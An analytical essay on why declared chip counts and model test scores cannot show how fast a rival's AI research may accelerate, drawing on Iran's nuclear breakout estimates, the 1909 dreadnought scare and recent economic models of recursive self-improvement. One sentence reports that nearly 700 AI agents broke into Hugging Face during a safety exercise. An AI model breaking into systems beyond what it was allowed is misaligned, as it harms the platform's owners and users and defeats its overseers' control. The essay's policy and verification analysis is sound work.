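# Why Declarations of Chips and Model Tests Cannot Reassure States Against a Rival's Intelligence Explosion

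## What states declare about AI and what they fear

Rival states have long tried to lower the danger of war by sharing information about their forces. In these confidence-building measures, states exchange data or give notice of planned actions to reduce mistaken fears, without accepting limits on the forces they may have. Researchers and officials now discuss similar measures for artificial intelligence. The natural things to declare are those a state can count or score, namely its advanced chips, the data centers that house them, and the test results of its most capable models.

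Suppose that one state, B, gives its rival, A, such a list. B has 500,000 AI chips in six data centers, and its best model completes 60 percent of a set of hard engineering tasks. A's intelligence services check every line and find the list true and complete. A's own figures are about the same. A's government now knows where B stands, but it also wants to know where B will be in a year, and the same accurate list is consistent with several answers. If B's researchers find training methods that get twice as much out of each chip, B's 500,000 chips will do what a million do now. If B has put its own models to work on AI research and the methods improve twentyfold, the same chips will do what ten million do now.

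### What confidence-building measures are for

Confidence-building measures address misperception. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) lists those used in the Cold War and their successors: direct telephone lines for nuclear crises, reports on arms transfers, foreign observers at military exercises, rules for peacetime encounters between rival navies, and the data exchanges of the Treaty on Conventional Forces in Europe.

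Advance notice of military exercises shows how such a measure works. A general who sees an army assembling across the border cannot easily tell an exercise from preparation for an attack. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the signatories agreed to give at least 21 days' notice of maneuvers by more than 25,000 troops. If an announced exercise starts and ends on schedule, the neighbor can relax, and an unannounced assembly becomes a warning. This works because an army takes weeks to assemble and outsiders can see it happening.

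Hotlines address a different mistake, misreading who ordered an action or why. They also work only if the other side answers. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023, China's People's Liberation Army refused a hotline call from the American defense secretary, Lloyd Austin. Shoker and colleagues cite researchers who attributed the refusal to a view among some in the Chinese military that transparency is a disadvantage.

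Their paper records a workshop that OpenAI's geopolitics team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held in 2023 for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. The participants asked which measures would suit foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. They proposed crisis hotlines, the sharing of incident reports, and marks that let people trace AI-generated content to its origin. They also wanted rivals to run table-top crisis simulations together and to take part in collaborative red teaming, in which testers from several parties try to draw dangerous behavior out of a model. Developers could also share test sets, such as questions about weapons that a model should refuse.

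The system card is the proposal closest to a declaration of capability. In it, a developer describes a model's intended uses, its limitations and the results of red teaming. Outsiders learn about the model without getting access to it or to the research details that would let them copy it. Workshop participants acknowledged that outsiders struggle to verify a card, partly because it often documents the base model, while the public gets a later version with added safety training. Verification is harder between adversaries, since a state may have reasons to exaggerate or under-report its model's abilities. The workshop proposed backing up the cards with joint red teaming.

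The workshop's participants observed that states dislike agreements that reveal their capabilities, but they assumed that safety research and performance research are separate. Rivals could then cooperate on safety and keep their performance research secret, much as companies already publish safety tools and guard their training methods. This is a sensible bargain for the dangers the workshop had in mind (accidents, weapons in the wrong hands, escalation through a misunderstanding). But a state like A, which fears the speed of its rival's research, wants to see the performance research that the bargain keeps secret.

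### Stocks, flows and the uses of computing power

A *stock* is an amount that a state holds at a given moment, such as its chips or the ability of its best model. A *flow* is a rate of change, such as chips added per month or improvement per year. B's list is a snapshot declaration, a statement of stocks at one date. The test score is also a stock, although people are tempted to treat it as a sign of how fast B is improving. Two snapshots taken a year apart give the average flow for that year, but that average is a guide to the coming year only if B keeps doing research in the same way.

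The flow that is hardest to see from outside is improvement in *algorithmic efficiency*, or how little training computation a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. If a developer needed 100 units of computation for a certain test score last year and needs 25 this year, algorithmic efficiency has risen fourfold. The gain may come from better data preparation or a change to a few lines of training code, neither of which alters the building. Participants in the 2023 workshop expected hardware controls to fall short in preventing misuse, partly because of algorithmic improvements.

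Chips also do different kinds of work. A developer uses some for training, the long computations that produce a new model, and others for experiments, the many smaller runs that test ideas before researchers try them in a large one. The rest run finished models for paying customers or the developer's own staff. A developer can often switch a chip from one job to another, within limits set by the chip's memory and its connections to other chips. If B moves 100,000 chips from serving customers to research, its research may speed up a great deal while its declared total stays at 500,000.

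This freedom matters more as models learn to do research themselves. *Automated AI research* means AI systems doing some or all of the work of improving AI systems. Research is partly automated when a model writes the code for an experiment that a person designed. If it were fully automated, models would also choose the questions, interpret the results and decide what to try next. B's research capacity would then depend partly on how many copies of a model it can run and how fast each one works. B could expand that capacity by reassigning chips, perhaps over a weekend, without hiring anybody.

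### What the fear is, and what would reduce it

When AI research is automated, better models do better research, which yields better models. Two terms for what may follow are easy to confuse. An *intelligence explosion* is a very rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI systems improving AI systems, though some economists reserve the term for growth that becomes infinite in finite time. *Self-sustaining acceleration* means that improvement keeps speeding up even though the number of people and chips stays constant. This happens when a one-percent rise in algorithmic efficiency raises the pace of algorithmic improvement by more than one percent.

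Rapid progress and self-sustaining acceleration can each occur without the other. If B automates most of its research within a few months and in effect gains ten times as many researchers, it might make several years' progress in one year and then slow down as the easy discoveries run out. That would be an explosion on the first definition, even though the acceleration did not sustain itself. A feedback loop only just strong enough to keep accelerating, on the other hand, might start so slowly that outsiders notice nothing for years. State A has reason to worry even about a burst that fades, since a lead of several years may be enough for B's purposes. Proof that B's research cannot accelerate forever would therefore only partly reassure State A.

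A needs a lower probability that B will overtake it before it can respond. That probability depends on how quickly B could move and how long A would take to notice and respond, and a change in either can reassure A. If B needed a year to turn a research advantage into a decisive one, and A could detect and answer the attempt within three months, A might accept knowing much less about B's laboratories.

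Elementary probability shows when a declaration helps. Suppose state A thinks there is a 20 percent chance that state B's research is in a fast, automated phase, which makes the odds one to four. A then receives a true figure from B. To update the odds, A multiplies them by the probability of seeing that figure if B's research is in that phase, divided by the probability of seeing it if it isn't.

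new odds = old odds × P(figure | fast) ÷ P(figure | slow)

If a count of 500,000 chips is equally likely under slow and fast research, the ratio is one, and A still puts the chance at 20 percent after the most careful inspection. If B can instead supply a figure that is four times as likely under slow research as under fast, the odds fall to one to sixteen and the chance to about 6 percent. The ratio for chip counts is not exactly one, because a state with very few chips cannot run many automated researchers, so a small count is somewhat reassuring. Between rivals with large and similar holdings, the ratio may well be close to one. It can also exceed one, because a confidence-building measure removes mistaken fears, but if A's fear is correct, an honest figure will increase it.

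### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese officials held the first session of a new AI dialogue in September 2026, within their regular trade consultations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry briefing reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a standing dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The official wordings, reproduced in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely, except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". "Super Intelligence" is Donald Trump's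 preferred name for AI in general, so its use does not mean that the two sides have agreed to discuss systems beyond human ability.

The incident channel resembles the hotlines and incident sharing of the 2023 workshop. Specialists who spoke to VOA expected it to be used to report accidents and saw little prospect of technical cooperation. Paul Triolo of DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, a consultancy, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo added that both governments would first need rules requiring their companies to report such events.

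On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to use their dialogue to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (bdnews24, 2026), but the exchange had not yet taken place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the 19th. The next day Bessent said in a television interview that they had agreed humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

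This last agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted. China's foreign ministry wrote of keeping AI under human control but did not mention limits on military systems, according to the Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The article also cited a narrower precedent from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the new understanding.

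The two governments then set 27 November for the next session of the dialogue, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported. By 4 December they were publicly arguing about chips again. Washington had tightened its export controls and moved to stop Chinese companies from renting high-end computing power in third countries, and Beijing warned against a "technological iron curtain", Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* reported.

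None of these arrangements, as the governments have described them, obliges either side to disclose how fast its AI research is going. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A notice of such an incident could inadvertently show Beijing what American models can already do, but not how much they speed up OpenAI's researchers. An exchange of testing practices would cover testing methods. Even if the two sides also shared results, these would describe models nearly ready for release, and a company can use a model in its own research well before that stage. The military understanding concerns the use of AI in war.

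Some former American officials told Chow (*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026) that AI safety talks give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. It seems plausible that talks give a general impression of these, since a delegation that explains which risks worry it also reveals a little of what its laboratories have seen. But the delegation chooses what to mention, and it is hard to infer from a general impression how fast Chinese AI is improving.

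Fuller disclosure is also unlikely soon. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, judged that the September results may be close to the most the relationship can bear, because China is near enough to the American lead to believe it can catch up. More ambitious proposals cover similar subjects. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri suggested that the dialogue should next address what developers must do before they release a system. Such duties could make released models safer in both countries, but a laboratory that released nothing could satisfy all of them while its models improved one another.

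## When counting works: estimating the time to a nuclear weapon

Declared holdings do sometimes show how fast a rival could move. The *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), which Iran agreed with six world powers in return for the lifting of sanctions, capped the number of machines Iran could use to enrich uranium and the amount of enriched uranium it could keep. From those two numbers, outsiders worked out that Iran would need about a year to make enough material for one bomb. This estimate was Iran's *breakout time*, the time a state would need to go from its declared position to a decisive capability.

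### Enrichment and separative work

Natural uranium consists almost entirely of two isotopes, forms of the element that differ slightly in mass. About 0.7 percent is uranium-235, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot do so on its own. Most power reactors run on uranium with around 5 percent uranium-235, while bomb designers prefer more than 90 percent. To raise the uranium-235 share, engineers turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and spin it in centrifuges at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. The heavier molecules drift toward the wall, which leaves the gas near the axis richer in uranium-235. Each centrifuge raises the share only slightly, so engineers connect hundreds or thousands of them in chains called cascades.

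Physicists measure the effort of this sorting in separative work units (SWU). The effort per kilogram of product depends only on the concentration of uranium-235 in the starting material, the product and the waste, not on the machine used. In *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, the physicist John Holdren calculates that if the waste contains 0.3 percent uranium-235, a kilogram of uranium enriched to 5 percent takes 7.29 SWU to make from natural uranium, and a kilogram enriched to 93 percent takes 202.

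Most of that work comes early. A plant needs 19.7 kg of 5 percent uranium and only 58 SWU to make a kilogram of 93 percent uranium. Producing the 19.7 kg has already taken about 144 SWU, so 71 percent of the enrichment work for a bomb is done by the time the uranium reaches reactor grade. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235, and enriching it to 5 percent leaves only 19 of the 140. A forecast therefore has to count the stock of low-enriched uranium as well as the machines.

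### From 5,060 centrifuges to a year

The 2015 agreement allowed Iran to enrich uranium with 5,060 first-generation IR-1 centrifuges for ten years. For 15 years, Iran could keep no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, enriched to at most 3.67 percent. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* uses these limits to estimate how long Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for a bomb. It assumes that a bomb contains 16 kg of finished weapon-grade metal and that 20 percent of the material is lost in processing, so Iran would have to produce 20 kg of weapon-grade uranium. Starting from natural uranium, this takes about 4,000 separative work units (SWU). An IR-1 delivered about 0.79 SWU a year, based on production data from the enrichment plant at Natanz.

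5,060 machines × 0.79 SWU per machine per year ≈ 4,000 SWU per year

4,000 SWU ÷ 4,000 SWU per year = 1 year

If Iran had started from low-enriched uranium, it would have needed only 955 SWU, which the same machines could have produced in 2.9 months. But it would also have needed 1,053 kg of low-enriched gas, more than three times the permitted stock. In November 2015, before the limits took effect, Iran held 8,306 kg, enough for seven bombs. With the 9,000 or so centrifuges it was running that autumn, it could in theory have enriched enough uranium for one bomb in 1.6 months.

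The permitted 300 kg would have helped a little. It was 28 percent of the low-enriched gas needed for one bomb, so Iran could have made about that share of the material by the quick route and the rest from natural uranium, in nine to ten months altogether. The usual international benchmark for one bomb is larger than the Wisconsin Project's, at 25 kg of uranium-235, as the Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* explains. Another Washington Institute analysis puts the enrichment work for that amount at about 5,000 SWU. The permitted machines would then have needed 15 months from natural uranium, or a little over a year with the 300 kg. Both calculations come to about a year.

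### What the estimate depends on

The estimate depends on a complete inventory, because a hidden enrichment plant would have made the arithmetic irrelevant. American intelligence agencies thought that if Iran decided to build a bomb, it would probably use secret facilities, which the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* calls a "sneak-out". The agreement therefore let inspectors monitor the supply chain as well as the plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, was to monitor Iran's uranium ore concentrate for 25 years, and its centrifuge rotors and bellows (the flexible joints that let long rotors spin faster) for 20 years. To run a secret plant, Iran would have had to obtain both uranium and centrifuges without the inspectors noticing.

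Counting also needs a known and stable rate of conversion from holdings to output. The 0.79 SWU figure was measured. An earlier estimate in the Federation of American Scientists' *Calculating Output of the New Iranian Uranium Enrichment Plant*, also based on inspectors' reports, was only about 0.5, which would have lengthened the estimated year to 19 months. The agreement kept the rate steady by barring Iran from accumulating enriched uranium with newer models and by requiring it to replace failed machines with others of the same type. Still, the Wisconsin Project warned that a rise in production was hard to interpret, because the centrifuges might have become more efficient or Iran might have run more of them when no inspector was there.

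The estimate also requires a fixed target quantity. The amount of uranium-235 needed for a bomb depends on physics and the designer's skill. Experts disagree about the amount, and some think Iran could have used 7 kg of weapon-grade uranium if it accepted a yield slightly below that of the Hiroshima bomb. This would cut the one-year estimate to about five months. But a government that believes the lower figure can use it in the same formula, and a year of good progress by Iran's engineers won't change the amount required.

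Once it had enough material for one bomb, Iran would still have to turn the gas into metal, shape it, assemble a device and fit it to a missile. Holdren cites estimates of between a month and a year for making the weapon from that material. The Arms Control Association adds that a state would be unlikely to abandon its treaty commitments for a single untested bomb, and that making several would take longer. The published one-year estimate was therefore cautious for the declared plants, because it ended when Iran had enough material for one bomb, well before it could have used a weapon.

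Finally, the time between inspections has to be shorter than the breakout time. If inspectors visit every month and Iran begins its attempt the day after a visit, a breakout time of 12 months leaves other governments 11 months to act. With the breakout time of autumn 2015, which was 1.6 months, the same schedule could have left them less than three weeks. AI agreements will need such a response window too. The agreement with Iran also provided for electronic seals and instruments that measure enrichment continuously, which shorten the time between a violation and its discovery.

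### The same count with faster machines

The United States left the agreement in May 2018. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits a year later and stopped carrying out its commitments altogether in February 2021. Among other things, it enriched uranium with newer centrifuges. The Washington Institute puts the output of the IR-2m and IR-4 models at 3 to 5 SWU a year per machine, and Holdren puts that of Iran's newest generation at 6 to 10. The table applies the Wisconsin Project's method to the midpoints of these ranges and holds the number of machines at 5,060.

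| Centrifuges | SWU per machine per year | Months to one bomb from natural uranium | Months to one bomb from ample low-enriched uranium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,060 first-generation (IR-1) | 0.79 | 12 | 2.9 |
| 5,060 IR-2m or IR-4 | 4 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 5,060 of the newest generation | 8 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

A declaration of "5,060 centrifuges" would be true in every row of the table, but someone who knew only that number could be wrong about the time to a weapon by a factor of ten.

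Iran's actual breakout time fell as it added centrifuges and enriched uranium. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* (2020) estimated it at 3.8 months in late February 2020, with a range of 3.1 to 4.6 months. According to the *Analysis of Sept 2022 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2022), Iran's operating enrichment capacity later rose from 12,600 to about 16,600 SWU a year within one reporting period. That increase was as large as the total capacity the 2015 agreement allowed.

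Iran also enriched some of its uranium to 60 percent, which leaves very little further enrichment to do. By Holdren's figures, enriching that material to 93 percent takes only 110 to 140 SWU per weapon. He puts Iran's total capacity before June 2025 at 60,000 to 100,000 SWU a year, so on paper Iran could have enriched enough for one weapon in less than a day. This calculation assumes that the machines run perfectly, which the Washington Institute thought unlikely, and Iran would have had to rearrange its cascades first.

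Still, analysts could follow all this as it happened, because inspectors inside the enrichment plants reported how many centrifuges of each type Iran had installed and how much uranium it held at each level of enrichment. As the rate of conversion changed, the analysts put the new rate into the formula.

### After the inspectors lost access

The inventory was already incomplete before the bombing. In June 2022 Iran removed the cameras and other monitoring equipment that the IAEA had installed under the agreement. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency lost "continuity of knowledge" about Iran's centrifuge production as a result and does not expect to recover it. The term means an unbroken record of what inspectors have seen, sealed or filmed. Inspectors could still count the machines in the declared plants, and they last visited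 the three enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow between 27 May and 11 June 2025.

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in nine days later. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and Iran suspended cooperation. The agency's last estimate, for the day the attacks began, was 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, of which 440.9 kg was enriched to as much as 60 percent. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again from 28 February 2026. A year after the first attacks, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2026) reported that the agency could not give the current size, composition or whereabouts of the stock, or the number of centrifuges. The agency had been able to inspect only the nuclear power plant at Bushehr.

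One of the missing items is an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and the agency planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing started that day. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Later that month the United States, Britain, France and Germany urged Iran to readmit inspectors to the bombed sites, as Murphy reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, replied that the agency could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

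The physics of enrichment is the same as in 2015, but nobody outside Iran has the numbers the formula needs. Holdren, writing in May 2026, thought it impossible to say how long Iran would now need, so he worked through cases. If Iran could recover a quarter of its 60 percent uranium and 1 percent of its centrifuges, it could make about 70 kg of weapon-grade uranium, enough for three bombs, in four and a half months. But it might have access to far less than that, or to more. Public statements by American officials left open the possibility that Iran could get hold of a useful quantity of the 60 percent material within a month. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the plants that inspectors knew best, so Iran's capacity has almost certainly fallen, but its breakout time has become more uncertain.

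### The naval scare of 1909

In the naval scare of 1909, people in Britain worried about how fast Germany was building dreadnoughts, the big-gun battleships and battle cruisers that had made older warships obsolete. Germany's published naval law of 1908 provided for four new ones a year until 1911, and a naval attaché could hope to count the hulls on their slipways. In the winter of 1908–09, however, the British Admiralty came to suspect that Germany was building ahead of its programme. Guns, armour and especially gun mountings took a long time to make, and the arms manufacturer Krupp had greatly enlarged its works. If Krupp was making these parts in advance, Germany could finish a ship much sooner after laying its keel. Britain had long relied on building faster than Germany, but counting keels could no longer show whether it still did.

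The suspicion had some basis. The German navy had promised two ships of the 1909 programme to private shipyards months before parliament voted the money. It said that early orders kept the shipbuilders from driving up the price.

In March 1909 the British government warned Parliament that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912. The German ambassador, Count Metternich, assured the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, that Germany was not accelerating and would have 13 by the end of 1912. Grey proposed that the naval attachés of both countries visit each other's shipyards to check each ship's progress. Germany declined. Visits might have only partly reassured the British, because some of the components they worried about would have been in Krupp's factories. Talks on exchanging shipbuilding information continued on and off for the next few years but never produced a working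 arrangement.

Some ministers wanted four new dreadnoughts, and the Admiralty wanted more. The cabinet agreed to build four at once and four more if necessary, while a public campaign used the slogan "We want eight, and we won't wait." In July the government committed to all eight, citing Austro-Hungarian and Italian building plans as well as Germany's. Germany had nine dreadnoughts in service at the end of March 1912 and 13 by the end of the year, as Metternich had promised. Winston Churchill, who had argued in cabinet for the smaller number, later wrote in *The World Crisis* that there had been no secret German dreadnoughts. The German assurances about numbers were true, and Britain built the extra ships partly because it had no way to check them.

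### Questions for AI

To forecast a rival's AI from its declared holdings, a state would need answers to the same kinds of questions that inspectors and physicists once answered about Iran's uranium.

- Can it get a complete inventory of what the rival could use to improve its AI?
- Is there a known and stable rate at which those holdings turn into progress?
- What is the fixed target, the level of capability that would be decisive?
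- Can inspectors check the holdings more often than the time the rival would need to reach that level?

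## Why identical declarations fit different growth paths

Two states with the same chips and the same test scores can advance from their declared positions at different speeds. In AI research, a better model helps researchers find the next improvement, and the strength of this feedback can differ between states. Iran's enriched uranium did not speed up its centrifuges, so analysts could treat each machine's output as fixed and estimate how long Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for a bomb by dividing the amount still needed by the total rate of output.

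### Elasticity and the two feedback loops

In economics, an *elasticity* is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay the same. If a laboratory hires 10 percent more researchers and its discoveries come 4 percent faster, the elasticity of discovery with respect to researchers is about 0.4.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) applies elasticities to AI systems that help to improve AI systems. Two of its nine authors work at METR, which measures what advanced AI systems can do. They explain in a note (METR, 2026) that they did the work because AI capabilities have grown rapidly for five years and anyone assessing the risks needs a view on whether that growth will accelerate.

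They start from algorithmic efficiency, written *A* (not the state A of the earlier example). *A* doubles when the same result takes half the computation. One simple measure of *A* is the time it takes to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. By that measure, *A* rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or by a factor of roughly 2.5 each year. The pace of improvement, dA/dt, is how much *A* rises per year.

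*A* affects the pace through two loops. In the self-feedback loop, which comes from Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation, past discoveries directly affect the search for new ones. They can help by giving researchers better tools, or hinder by using up the easy ideas. If the elasticity of the pace with respect to *A* is 0.3, doubling *A* raises the pace by 23 percent. Economists have found elasticities well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, which is why steady progress there has needed more and more researchers.

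In the core loop, a higher *A* yields a more capable model from the same chips, and a more capable model does more of the research. The strength of this loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Suppose a one-percent rise in *A* raises capability by 0.5 percent, and a one-percent rise in capability raises the pace by 1.4 percent. The core loop then contributes 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7. Adding the 0.3 from self-feedback gives a total feedback strength, E, of 1.

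E = self-feedback + (effect of *A* on capability × effect of capability on the pace)

The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration is E = 1. At that value, doubling *A* doubles the pace, so *A* keeps growing by the same percentage each year. When E is below 1, the pace does not keep up with *A* and percentage growth declines. When E is above 1, percentage growth rises as *A* does.

Complete automation of research does not guarantee that E exceeds 1. Cunningham and colleagues point out that ideas may become harder to find faster than the machines become better at finding them. An intelligence explosion is therefore not certain, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set one off.

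### Three paths from one starting point

Suppose that the effect of capability on the pace of research is uncertain. If it is 1.0 instead of 1.4, and the other two elasticities stay as they were, E is 0.8. If it is 2.0, E is 1.3. The path of *A* then follows from

dA/dt = g × A^E

with *A* set to 1 at the start. The constant g is the same in all three cases. Its value is about 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3), so *A* begins by growing at a rate that would triple it in a year.

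| Feedback strength E | *A* after 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 6.2 | 13 |
| 1.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 27 |
| 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 36 | about 3 million |

With E at 1.3, the first doubling of *A* takes almost seven months, and each later doubling takes 19 percent less time than the one before it. Infinitely many doublings therefore take a little over three years in total, at which point the equation gives an infinite *A*. The last entry in the table is not a forecast, since something in the real world would limit growth before then, but it shows how soon the paths diverge.

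A state that declared its chips and its model's test score at the start would report the same figures in every row. If it also truthfully declared its current rate of improvement, which is more than any government has proposed, that figure would be threefold a year in every row too. A rival that had verified both the level and the rate still could not tell whether efficiency would be 6 or 36 times as high in two years.

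After a year, *A* stands at 2.7, 3.0 or 3.8, but a rival working from outside is unlikely to tell even the lowest of these from the highest. Outside experts disagree widely about the current rate. Cunningham and colleagues cite two recent estimates of the yearly gain from all improvements to training, one 3.5-fold and the other 10-fold. The laboratory's own staff could distinguish the paths more easily by comparing growth at the beginning and end of the year. By the end, the annual rate would have fallen to 2.5-fold with E at 0.8 and risen to about fivefold with E at 1.3.

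*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much evidence an ideal observer would need in a model where improvements arrive at random moments. The observer sees each improvement as it arrives, knows the starting rate, and has only to decide whether the rate is constant or rising by a known amount. If E is 1.39 (the paper's illustrative value) and each improvement doubles efficiency, the formula implies that the observer needs about eight improvements to keep the risk of error to 5 percent. By then only about a tenth of the expected time to the explosion remains. If each improvement raises efficiency by 10 percent, the observer needs about 29 of them, and a third of the time remains. A foreign government has much less information. It sees papers and model releases, often months late, and doesn't know what degree of acceleration to look for.

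### Feedback strength can change

A constant E keeps the arithmetic simple, but real feedback would probably rise and fall. It may rise as better models take over more of the research. Cunningham and colleagues remark that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. It may fall if another input runs short, such as human judgment, data or computing power for experiments.

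Some of the falls in the computation needed for training would come quickly. Suppose training a model has two stages, each taking 50 units of computation, and AI is good at improving only one of them. If AI cuts that stage's computation to a tenth, the total drops from 100 units to 55. If it cuts it to a hundredth, the total is still 50.5. Overall efficiency can never more than double this way, because the other stage still takes 50 units. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. A rival watching from outside could mistake a spurt that is about to end for the start of an explosion.

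*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes a similar distinction between a temporary rise in growth and a sustained one. In its model, research depends on effective computing power, which grows as algorithms improve, and on tasks that only people can do, whose share shrinks as AI improves. Whether the acceleration lasts depends on which of these two constraints eases more slowly. A laboratory could therefore become much more efficient and still fail to accelerate for long, because the last human tasks are hard to automate. It could also start to accelerate when one of those tasks is automated, with little warning in its earlier record. So even if a state managed to measure E and declared it truthfully, its rival would learn the value for that date only.

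### A threshold that no test score marks

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches the same threshold from another direction. His measure resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic, the average number of people whom each case infects. It is

R = χ × a ÷ σ

where a, the recursive gain, is how much a small increase in an AI system's research ability could raise later research productivity. The factor χ (chi) is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, approval and training and ends up in the next system. Multiplied together they give the realized gain. Dividing by σ (sigma), the rate at which further progress becomes harder, gives R. When R is above 1, a small advance leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. When R is below 1, its effects die away.

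Under two assumptions, E is above 1 exactly when R is. Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, by how far AI has cut the cost of a fixed set of research tasks. If that scale rises in step with the logarithm of *A*, and we ignore the delay between cycles, E equals 1 plus the realized gain minus σ.

The formula does not include the model's capability. Two laboratories could have the same model, with a recursive gain of 3, and face the same difficulty, with σ at 2. In one, 40 percent of the AI's potential contribution gets through to the next system, because people check everything slowly and test machines are scarce, so R is 0.6. The other has streamlined its checks and gets 80 percent through, so its R is 1.2. Both would declare the same test scores. The slower laboratory could also cross the threshold later by changing its procedures, without improving its model.

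Crossing the threshold may not be noticeable at first. Suppose the development cycle takes six months and, without feedback, a laboratory's lead over its expected path would shrink by almost two-thirds in a year, because a laboratory that gets ahead meets harder problems sooner. If R is 1.1, Burtsev's formula implies that a small lead would grow instead, but would take nearly 11 years to double. Extra staff and chips would speed up the laboratory's research, but in the basic model they would not change R.

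Burtsev simulated several futures that have the same starting capability, baseline productivity and six-month cycle, and differ only in recursive gain. He set the threshold for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly broad human competence) halfway to the limit of what current research methods can achieve, and the threshold for superintelligence four-fifths of the way.

| Recursive gain a | R at the start | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
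|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 3.75 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The case with a gain of 3 is perhaps the most awkward for an outside observer. R starts below 1, rises slightly above it as more of the AI's work gets through, and falls below it again well before AGI. Even so, AGI arrives in about half the time it would take without feedback. Burtsev chose the years to fit expert surveys and says they are not forecasts.

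Laboratories also read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and use the same software, so an advance in one can raise productivity in another. Suppose that every unit of advance in a laboratory produces 0.7 units there in the next cycle and 0.4 units at a rival. Each laboratory alone is below the threshold. But if both start with one unit, each has 1.1 in the next cycle (0.7 from its own work and 0.4 from the other's), and the pair accelerates. Two states could therefore each truthfully declare that their own research cannot sustain an acceleration, even though the two research systems together sustain one.

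Two laboratories can accelerate together without one overtaking the other. If only one of them has the initial advance, the total grows from 1 to 1.1 to 1.21 over two cycles, while the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.3 to 0.09. The gap closes because knowledge flows equally in both directions. Burtsev's simulation of rival blocs used weaker, uneven flows, with each bloc below the threshold and the network as a whole at about 1.15. How much such a network would worry a particular state depends on which way the knowledge flows, and a list of its rival's holdings does not show that.

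### What would put a limit on a rival's speed

One useful limit would be a ceiling on E. If a rival improves threefold a year and its E cannot exceed 1, its efficiency can rise at most ninefold in two years. The limit is 12-fold if the ceiling is 1.1, and 36-fold if it is 1.3. The ceiling can be slightly above the threshold of 1. With E at 1.01, the equation gives an infinite *A* only after 91 years, and no government would base its defense plans on that. This leeway matters because some value slightly above 1 always fits the record almost as well, so no fixed number of observations can rule out every value above 1, as Li and colleagues show.

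To be confident in a ceiling, a rival would need a reason to think feedback cannot strengthen. Scarce computing power or the difficulty of dividing up research might provide one. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, observes that a manufacturer can double its output by doing everything twice, but two research teams that do the same work learn little more than one. Such limits could delay an explosion even after AI has taken over all research, but they could loosen if AI systems became better at coordinating with each other.

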